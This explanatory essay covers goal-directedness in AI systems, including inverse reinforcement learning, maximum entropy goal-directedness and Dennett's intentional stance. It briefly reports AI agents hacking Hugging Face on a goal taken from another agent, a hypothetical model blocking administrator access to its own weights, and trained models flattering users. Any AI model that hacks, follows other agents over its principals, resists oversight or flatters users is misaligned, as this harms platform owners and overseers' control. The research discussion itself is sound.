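# How modeling choices change whether an AI system counts as pursuing a goal

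## Goals, policies and what an observer has to choose

An AI system pursues a goal when its behavior makes sense as an attempt to bring something about. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal explains that behavior. Researchers want to measure it because a goal, if the system has one, helps them predict what the system will do in untested situations. Many accounts of how AI could cause serious harm also begin with a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. However, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems".

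Two careful observers can agree about every command an AI system ran and still disagree about whether it had a goal of its own, because they modeled the system differently. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and that this goal came from another AI agent and not from any human. An observer who treats a single agent as the system may well decide that it was following instructions and had no aim of its own, since it received the goal from elsewhere. To an observer who treats the whole group as the system, the goal looks like the group's own, because nobody outside the group supplied it.

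The choices are easier to see in a much smaller case. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) describe a mouse at the center of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, compare the mouse in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* to a language model on a server that may or may not be trying to block administrator access to its own weights. In both cases, an observer has to make the same kinds of choices to decide whether the system is pursuing a goal.

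### Policies, utilities and horizons

A policy is a rule for picking an action given what the system observes, and the rule may involve chance. "Go to the side where the cheese is", "always go left" and "go toward the cheese four times in five" are all policies. If chance plays no part, the mouse has only four possible policies: go toward the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. We write π(a | s) for the probability that a system with policy π takes action a when it observes s.

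A policy describes what a system does, and a utility function describes what it supposedly wants by assigning a number to each outcome. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A policy is optimal for a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by the probability of each outcome. Always going toward the cheese averages +1. Going toward it four times in five averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Always going left averages 0, since the cheese is on the left half the time. The scale is arbitrary, since +10 and −10 would rank the policies in the same order. When the numbers are given step by step, researchers usually speak of a reward function.

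Researchers often model the consequences of actions with a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes that can be described this way. The state is the square the model occupies, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the model where it was. The researchers set the goal square, so they knew which goal the model was supposed to pursue. Someone observing a mouse isn't given its reward function and must infer one from its behavior.

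The time horizon is how far ahead outcomes count. If a mouse moves only once, the observer has no horizon to choose. But if the cheese is two moves away, an observer who scores only the first move will find every policy equally good, since no mouse has reached the cheese yet. Arghal and colleagues stopped each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest path, to filter out runs in which the model was stuck moving back and forth. A discount factor reduces the weight of later outcomes gradually instead of cutting them off. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, cheese ten steps away counts for about 0.35 times as much as cheese now, and with a factor of 0.5 it counts for about a thousandth as much.

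(AI evaluators also use "time horizon" for something else: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes about half the time. Levine puts that figure at about sixteen hours for software tasks as of May 2026. It measures ability.)

### The parts of a frame

An observer has to make at least five choices before they can say that the mouse is pursuing the cheese. Together, these choices make up the observer's frame.

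| Choice | As the mouse example has it | Another possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The whole mouse | The mouse's brain, with its legs counted as part of the world |
| Action space | Left or right | Left, right or stay put |
| Outcome variables | Whether the mouse gets the cheese | Which square it ends up on |
| Time horizon | One move | The rest of the day |
| Hypotheses compared | "Wants cheese" against "moves at random" | "Wants cheese" against "repeats its last turn" |

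The observer has to choose these settings for the mouse, and even the ones that seem simple involve further choices. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this particular cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still go if it could only eat the cheese later. Perhaps it only wants to stop being hungry.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list of four items, which it calls a reference frame: a boundary, a set of variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and a decision about which changes in behavior count as adapting. It also argues that agency exists only relative to such a frame, though one can accept the list without accepting that claim.

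### Which goal, how strongly, and whether there is one

People who argue about an AI system's goals often conflate three questions: whether it has a goal, which goal it has, and how strongly it is directed at that goal.

Asking which goal the mouse has assumes that it has one. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior, starts from this assumption. If an observer treats a rock's path down a hill as a series of decisions, some reward function will fit it. MacDermott and colleagues instead ask to what extent an observer can see a system as optimizing a goal. The answer is a number, which can be small. If a mouse goes toward the cheese 55 times in 100, seeking cheese fits its behavior better than avoiding cheese, but neither goal explains much. To decide whether the mouse counts as pursuing a goal, the observer also needs a criterion, such as a threshold for the number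 or a rival explanation that the goal must outperform.

Saying that an AI system pursues a goal can also mean that it acts on mental states such as beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of such states, and notes a debate over whether anyone is justified in ascribing them to AI systems. MacDermott and colleagues do not try to settle the debate. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Levine takes a similar view. He writes that the instinct to deny that software can have goals is right for calculators and compilers, but that even an AI agent's operator asks what it was trying to do when it books the wrong flight.

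### Having a goal and being able to reach it

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it. It may also have a bad nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

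Suppose two mice each get the cheese 80 percent of the time, while a mouse that chose by coin flip would get it 50 percent of the time. The first mouse's nose points the right way only 80 percent of the time, so 80 percent is the best it can do, and it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The second has a perfect nose and scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Because both succeed equally often in the maze, an observer has to test their noses separately to tell the mice apart.

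Everitt and colleagues did roughly this in March and April 2025 with language models that are now long out of date. They checked how well each model could estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, then gave it building tasks that required the same skill. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task, and most then failed to arrange the blocks as well as possible. But low performance did not always mean low goal-directedness, a distinction that is still relevant. On a task of planning and building towers amid distractions, no model was perfect, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

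Even these scores depend on the choice of outcome variable. Everitt and colleagues measured directedness toward the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their outputs short. A model that stops measuring early may be only weakly directed toward building good towers, or it may be fully directed toward some mixture of good towers and short answers.

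A system can also fail to reach its goal because it has false beliefs. A mouse that always runs away from cheese may dislike cheese, or it may love cheese and have its directions reversed. The same behavior fits many combinations of goals and beliefs, as Levine notes, and an observer can't recover both from behavior alone without further assumptions.

### Goals that fit everything

All the goals above have had some content. Nothing in the definition of a utility function requires any.

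A mouse that always goes left is a perfect maximizer if going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* generalizes this to any policy that fixes an action for every possible history of events. If U(h, a) is 1 when the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise, then the policy collects 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it collects less. Any system can therefore be described as doing exactly what it wants, whatever it does. AI Impacts' reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the point with a creature that only twitches.

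This method does not work for a mouse that flips a coin, since there is no single action to reward. A simpler method is to give every outcome the same value, which makes every policy optimal, including the mouse's coin flipping. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore consistent with every system whose outputs an observer reads as decisions, an observation that Abel and colleagues trace to early work on inverse reinforcement learning.

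A goal that seems reasonable can also fail to favor any action over another in some environments. In one version of their mouse example, Rajcic and Søgaard remove the cheese. No move is then better than any other for a mouse that wants cheese, and an observer can't distinguish pursuit of cheese from random wandering. In another version, they replace the cheese with a black hole, so the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it goes.

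Watching for longer does not solve the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior fails to identify the reward. The observer has to restrict which utility functions count, and MacDermott and colleagues mention two ways to do it. One is to define utility only over variables other than the system's own actions. The mouse can then no longer want to go left for its own sake, and if the only remaining variable is whether it gets the cheese, no utility function predicts that it always goes left. The other is to penalize complex utility functions, such as one that copies out a long policy case by case.

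A complexity penalty does not rule out the flat function, which is about as simple as a function can be. To exclude it, the observer must also require that the goal predict something. Abel and colleagues count any such principle as part of the frame, since the behavior does not supply it.

Four methods of ascribing goals handle this differently. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer looks for a reward function that would make the behavior optimal or nearly so. Many reward functions fit, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among them, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposes heuristics for this. Under Dennett's intentional stance, the observer ascribes a goal when doing so helps to predict the system. MacDermott and colleagues turn this into a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better a goal predicts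 behavior than random choice does. With compression, the observer compares the length of a description that mentions a goal with the length of a plain input-output rule, and calls the system a mere device if the rule is shorter. With causal models, the observer changes what the system's actions lead to and checks whether its behavior adapts. In Levine's example, a thermostat fails this test because, when connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it still turns the machine on whenever the temperature drops, which makes the room colder.

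## Inferring rewards with inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain what a system did in a known environment. Its great advantage is that the inferred function is explicit enough to be tested and shown wrong. If an observer infers that a mouse values the cheese square at 1 and every other square at 0, anyone can build a new maze, work out what a mouse with those values would do there, and check whether the real mouse does it.

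A bare policy does not predict behavior once the environment changes. For a maze of a hundred squares, the policy is a list of a hundred moves, which is useless once somebody moves a wall. A reward function may be a single number on a single square, and it still yields predictions after the wall has moved. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Cao and colleagues connect the point to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of forecasting from past patterns. People change their decision rules when circumstances change, so a forecaster has to know what they want.

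*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the inferred reward especially easy to inspect by expressing it as a program that a person can read and run. A language model writes candidate reward functions as code, and evolutionary search improves them until they fit an expert's behavior. In tests on simulated robots, grid worlds and Android phone tasks, agents trained on the inferred rewards performed well compared with agents trained on the true ones.

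A reward can be good enough to train on without being the one the expert had. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish using IRL to imitate a system from using it to learn what the system wants. The wrong reward is acceptable for imitation if it produces the right behavior, but not for identifying the system's goals.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

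Suppose the observer knows the environment and the system's whole policy π. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make that policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

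(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_π is a table whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state when the system follows π. P_a is the same table for a system that takes action a. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The inverse equals the infinite sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up the probabilities of being in each state now, one step from now, two steps from now and so on, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying it by R gives the expected total discounted reward from each state under π. The first bracket compares following π with taking action a once and then returning to π. The condition therefore means that no single departure from π, in any state, would increase the expected total discounted reward.

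A mouse lives in a world of two squares, one with cheese (C) and one empty (E). At each step it can stay or switch, and it receives the reward of the square it is in. An observer sees it switch from E to C and then stay there. With γ = 0.9, the long-run value of being in C is 10R_C, and that of being in E is R_E + 9R_C. The only way to depart from this behavior is to end up in E instead of C, which lowers the long-run value by 10R_C − (R_E + 9R_C) = R_C − R_E. Ng and Russell's condition is therefore R_C ≥ R_E. Rewards for C and E of 1 and 0, 100 and 0, 5 and 4.9, and −3 and −8 all satisfy it.

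A reward R that is zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, because the left side is then zero in every environment and for every policy, and 0 ≥ 0 is true. Watching the mouse in more mazes will never rule it out. Amin and Singh point out that no algorithm could be guaranteed to recognize a system with a flat reward, because a system that is indifferent to everything may happen to behave just like one that isn't. They therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward only when the true one is not flat.

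Ng and Russell choose the candidate rewards that maximize the margin by which the observed action beats the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards. For the two squares, the score to maximize is 2(R_C − R_E) − c(|R_C| + |R_E|). The observer picks the penalty c, and the mouse's behavior has no bearing on it. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If c is below 2, the score is highest when the reward is 1 for the cheese and −1 for the empty square. If c is above 2, the score is highest when both rewards are zero, so the mouse counts as wanting nothing.

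### Potential shaping

Scale and flatness are easy to spot. Potential shaping is a subtler ambiguity, because the alternative rewards can look like entirely different goals. The observer assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, the state's potential, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The system gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole run, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

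Suppose a mouse is in a corridor with a far square, a near square and then the cheese. Reaching the cheese earns 1 and ends the run, nothing else earns anything, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the near square is given a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0, stepping from far to near earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and stepping from near to the cheese earns 1 − 5 = −4. Starting from the far square, the whole run is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. The mouse also gains nothing by pacing back and forth, because turning back from the near square earns −5, which after discounting cancels the 4.5. The new reward function describes a mouse that likes reaching the near square and dislikes getting the cheese, but that mouse walks down the corridor exactly as the first one does.

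Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically if and only if one can be turned into the other by shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. An observer who sees only how the system ranks policies therefore cannot distinguish between reward functions related by these operations. Restricting what rewards may depend on can reduce this ambiguity. Amin and Singh consider rewards that depend only on the state, which excludes bonuses that depend on both a step's start and end states. They show that two such rewards lead to the same behavior in every possible environment only if they are the same up to scale and an added constant.

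### Systems that choose imperfectly

So far the mouse has always behaved optimally. A mouse that goes toward the cheese only four times in five is a problem for Ng and Russell's condition, which assumes optimal behavior. An optimal mouse would alternate between two moves only if they were equally good, so an observer who assumes this mouse is optimal must conclude that it doesn't care about cheese.

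The usual remedy is the Boltzmann or softmax model, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the system takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The sum runs over all available actions, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that it chooses an action with the highest Q(s, a) approaches 1.

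Suppose a system picks A over B 80 percent of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so the observer learns only that β times the utility gap between A and B equals ln 4, or about 1.39.

| What the system is like | Utility of A minus utility of B | β | Predicted share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A and chooses fairly reliably | 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Strongly prefers A and chooses unreliably | 10 | 0.139 | 80% |
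| Prefers B and tends to pick what it likes less | −1 | −1.39 | 80% |

All three fit equally well, however many choices the observer records. Observing choices among more options narrows the possibilities a little. If the system also picks A over C 98.5 percent of the time, the odds are about 64 to 1, and ln 64 is three times ln 4. The reward gap between A and C is then three times the gap between A and B in every row of the table, provided β is the same for both choices. The choices still don't determine the overall scale or sign of the gaps. The sign matters most if the system later becomes more competent. With β at +1.39, the system in the first row still chooses A over B 80 percent of the time, but the one in the last row chooses B equally often.

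Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain a related model that has scaled to much larger problems. The observer lists features that the reward might depend on, such as cheese eaten or steps taken, and counts how much of each the system collects on average. Many policies would collect the same amounts. Maximum causal entropy IRL selects the most random of them, on the principle that an observer shouldn't read more structure into the behavior than the counts require. That policy has the form

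π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a) and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

where r is a weighted sum of the features and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. V is a "soft" maximum, which lies somewhat above the value of the best option and rises with the number of good options. The feature weights come out of the same calculation, and the observer reads them as a reward function.

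To find the weights, the observer starts with a guess, computes the policy it implies, raises the weight of any feature that the real system collects more of than that policy does, and repeats. Suppose the only feature for the mouse is whether it gets the cheese. A weight of 0 implies that the mouse gets the cheese half the time. The real mouse gets it 80 percent of the time, so the weight rises until it settles at 1.39, which is ln 4 again. The answer looks unique because the model fixes β at 1.

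"Causal" means that the randomness at each step depends only on what the system knows by then. Gleave and Toyer show that when the environment is partly random, an older version without this feature can assign a high probability to any lucky path with a large enough reward, as if the system could control chance events. The modeled system then takes risky shortcuts that a sensible one would avoid.

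### Separating the planner from the reward

Few people would believe in a mouse that hates cheese and always picks what it hates, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether anything in the behavior justifies ruling out a negative β. They split a system into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function fits, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward is.

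One would like to say that such planners are contrived and that the simplest pair should win. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they construct three absurd pairs that do very well by this measure:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs π, together with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
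- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that last reward

Running any fitting planner on its reward produces π, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. In any programming language that can express operations like "negate" and "take the maximum" briefly, each absurd pair needs only a few lines more than that program, so all of them are close to the minimum length. If a sensible pair fits, then negating its reward and having the planner negate any reward it receives gives another pair that fits and is about as short.

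For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, the sensible pair is "pick the best option" and "cheese is worth 1", which is about as short as a fitting pair can be. Simplicity doesn't favor the absurd pairs here, but it doesn't rule them out either, so the question stays open. For people, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, so simplicity would favor an absurd pair. They support this with qualitative arguments. A sensible account of a person would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine by less. Judgments about such biases also vary between cultures and even within one person.

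The sign flip does not depend on a conjecture. A mouse that hates cheese and reliably does what is worst by its own preferences will run to the cheese in every maze. The practical stakes are also high. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, if nothing is known about the planner, any policy a system follows when trying to help will fall short by at least half the largest possible amount under some reward function that fits the behavior.

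Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the inference is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behavior. Researchers could build such assumptions into an algorithm, but the algorithm cannot learn them from observation alone. For example, it is reasonable in most cases to assume that the system is usually competent, but the observer still has to supply that assumption.

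### Observing more than one environment

If the observer assumes the agent is competent, experiments can reveal a great deal about its rewards. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on the way. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, the experimenter also learns something about how much more it values x than y.

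An experimenter who can arrange the environment at will can infer the reward of every state. The agent first chooses between pairs of states until the experimenter knows which states are best and worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for sure and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the gamble until the agent is indifferent. The probability of the best state in that gamble is the remaining state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the allowed error.

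Amin and Singh also used simulations to test how well a single environment reveals an agent's rewards. Each agent moved on a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With only one maze, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and penalty the researchers tried.

Cao and colleagues, who also study agents that choose with some randomness, calculate how much about the rewards remains undetermined when an agent is observed in only one environment. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free. An observer can choose any long-run value for each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed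 policy. The observer cannot separate what the system gets now from what it expects later, because its behavior depends on the two combined.

Observing the system in a second environment, or with a second discount factor, can distinguish between rewards that explain the same behavior. Cao and colleagues prove that if the same reward applies in both cases and the cases differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant. If the environments are nearly identical, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows β, which sets how random the system's choices are. The inferred rewards are ten times too large if the assumed β is ten times too small, and they have the wrong sign if β does.

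These results answer the worry about limited data. They don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because each one starts by fixing the planner.

### When the model of behavior is wrong

No real system is exactly optimal or exactly Boltzmann, so it matters how inaccurate the assumed model can be before the inferred reward is wrong. Skalse and Abate study an observer with unlimited data who assumes one model of behavior while the system follows another. They find that an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly only if the system also follows that model, though its positive β may differ from the assumed one.

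*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the easier task of identifying only which policies are optimal. Even for this task, the Boltzmann model can fail on a system that follows the maximum causal entropy model, because such a system may take a worse action more often than a better one.

This can reverse a verdict. Suppose a mouse can go left, where a single tunnel leads to cheese worth 1, or right, to a junction with ten tunnels, all worth nothing. In the maximum causal entropy model with no discounting, going left has a value of 1, but going right has a value of ln 10, or about 2.3, because the ten equal options raise the soft maximum. The mouse therefore goes right 79 percent of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with a positive β will infer that the mouse prefers the empty tunnels to the cheese, although its reward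 function gives a positive value only to the cheese.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how much the inferred reward can differ from the true one. They conclude that even a slightly wrong model of behavior can lead to a large difference. The errors they consider include a wrong discount factor.

An observer can know an AI's goal and still fail to predict its behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that picks one of two treatments to maximize an outcome score of 0 or 1. The observer knows this goal and knows that the AI correctly predicts how both treatments affect its training patients. Treatment 1 succeeds for 60 percent of those patients and treatment 0 for 40 percent. The AI then treats patients who take a second drug that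 fixes their blood pressure.

Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that agree on everything in the training data. In one, the new patients do well 80 percent of the time on treatment 1 and 20 percent on treatment 0. In the other, they do well 40 percent of the time on treatment 1 and 80 percent on treatment 0. The AI could have learned either model, so the observer cannot know which treatment it will choose. Across all the models that fit, the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage can be as low as −0.4 or as high as 0.8. The observer could narrow this range if the new condition had been more common in training. So even a correctly inferred goal predicts what a system will do in new situations only when combined with the system's beliefs, which can be only partly inferred from its behavior.

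### Language models

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. It is often hard to tell what this training rewarded. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to reconstruct these hidden objectives.

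*IR³* (2026) infers a reward by comparing a trained model with the baseline it started from. The method assumes that training multiplied the probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. For each prompt, the researchers take one answer from the trained model and several from the baseline, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The scores the network learns to assign serve as the reconstructed reward. Suppose the baseline flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers and the trained model in 40 percent. The odds of flattery have risen from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six, so the reward for a flattering answer is higher than the reward for a plain one by ln 6, or about 1.8.

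This choice of baseline affects which goal is inferred. If the baseline had already flattered users 40 percent of the time, the reconstructed reward would be the same for both kinds of answer. The method recovers what training changed, so a tendency the model had from the start will not show up. It also still has the older problem that several reward functions can produce the same policy, as *IR³* acknowledges.

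*rePIRL* (2026) applies IRL to reasoning, with the aim of training better models. It treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and learns a reward for each token from an expert's worked solutions. Unlike a copied policy, a learned reward can be combined with other rewards, such as one designed for questions the expert handles badly. Training better models this way would not show that the expert was pursuing the learned reward.

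Arghal and colleagues did not use IRL in their maze experiments, but their results show a difficulty it would face in inferring a language model's goals. In one set of 100 runs, they placed a key in the maze with no door for it to open. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward it. In another maze, where two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. An observer who treats this as a Boltzmann choice between the two paths, with β = 1 and no other reason to favor either, would infer that the key is worth about 0.72 to the model. Another observer, who knows that the prompt asked the model only to reach the goal square, would attribute the choice to distraction and assign the key no value.

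An experimenter could try to settle this with Amin and Singh's procedure. Arghal and colleagues doubt it would work, because it requires the agent to maximize utility perfectly and generalize perfectly to every new environment, and language models are unlikely to do either.

### When there may be no goal

All of these methods assume that there is a reward to find. If a mouse chooses its direction at random, maximum causal entropy IRL gives the cheese a weight of zero. If the mouse always goes left, the cheese also gets a weight of zero, but once the observer adds "went left" to the features, the mouse appears to have an overwhelming desire to go left. A weight of zero may therefore mean that the system has no goal or that its goal concerns something the observer didn't list, and a large weight may reflect a habit rather than a goal.

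To find out whether a goal explains the behavior at all, an observer has to compare the best-fitting reward function with an explanation that involves no goals. Maximum entropy goal-directedness uses this comparison.

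## The intentional stance and maximum entropy goal-directedness

Dennett argued that there is no deep difference between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is an attempt to turn his argument into a calculation.

### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, which also appears in his book *The Intentional Stance*, describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, an observer looks at what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will do what its designer intended. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody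 fills the clock with liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and they have to use the physical stance instead.

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires. By default, they assume that the system believes the relevant truths it has had a chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a trick of the light. For example, the mouse can smell that the cheese is on the left and it wants food, so the observer predicts that it will go left.

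Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior in many situations by taking the intentional stance. This criterion seems to include too many things. He admits that a lectern behaves just like a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new by treating it as an agent. We already knew that it would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

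A thermostat is a borderline case. We can say it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But it has no concept of heat, and an engineer could connect the same mechanism to a water tank or a train, where it would regulate water level or speed. At most, it believes something is too low and wants it to be higher.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognize shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, which narrows down what its internal states could be about. Dennett sees no "magic moment" at which it acquires real beliefs, and he places people much further along the same scale.

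*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, called the unity condition. Its example is an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and only these, so "it wants food" unifies behavior that a mechanical account would not. A thermostat's behavior does not need to be unified in this way, because one simple mechanism already explains all of it.

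### Why Dennett thinks the pattern is real

An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and a clever enough observer might be able to predict people the same way. The philosopher Robert Nozick based an objection on this idea, imagining Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone. If beliefs are only a prediction tool, we seem to have none from the Martians' point of view.

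Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker phone in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of the broker's fingers. The broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. The Martians would not see what all these movements have in common. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

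In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, even if nobody ever finds that description. His example is a picture made of 900 black and white dots, which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the picture is mostly black and white bars with a few dots out of place, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. As more dots are out of place, the list of exceptions grows until this description is no shorter than the full list.

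The intentional stance can greatly reduce the computation needed to predict a system. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. An observer could predict the grid by calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by finding a good move in the chess position and expecting the program to play it. The second method can fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it makes prediction feasible without a computer.

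Dennett distinguishes this pattern in behavior from a matching pattern inside the head. Fodor, a philosopher who held that beliefs are sentences in an internal language of thought, expected to find both. Dennett considers the pattern in behavior beyond doubt but the internal one an open question. If he is right, an observer can correctly say that a mouse wants cheese without knowing of anything in its brain that stands for cheese.

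Dennett's realism can leave open which goal a system has. Suppose Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her well, with some expected errors, and they mostly agree, but Brown's predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones can treat this as one of his expected errors, just as Brown does when he is wrong about what she orders for dinner. If the two accounts do about equally well over the long run, Dennett says, both patterns are real and no deeper fact decides between them, so the observer has to choose on practical grounds. Two accounts of an AI system's goals could likewise do equally well overall and still disagree about the occasion that matters most.

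### Having a goal and acting as if one had it

Many philosophers object that a system can behave exactly as if it had a goal without having one. They distinguish original from derived intentionality, where intentionality means being about something. An encyclopedia contains information about the world only because people wrote it and use it for that purpose, and a chess program has the goal of winning only because people gave it that goal. These philosophers hold that human thoughts are about things in their own right. Fred Dretske, who defended this view, wrote that even the most sophisticated computers "lack something that is essential".

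Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, responds with the example of a vending machine that was built to accept American quarters and is then moved to Panama, where it cannot tell some quarter-balboa coins from quarters. In the United States, the machine made a mistake whenever it accepted one of these coins. In Panama, once someone has chosen it to detect quarter-balboas, accepting a quarter is the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the meaning of its internal state depends on the job people selected it for.

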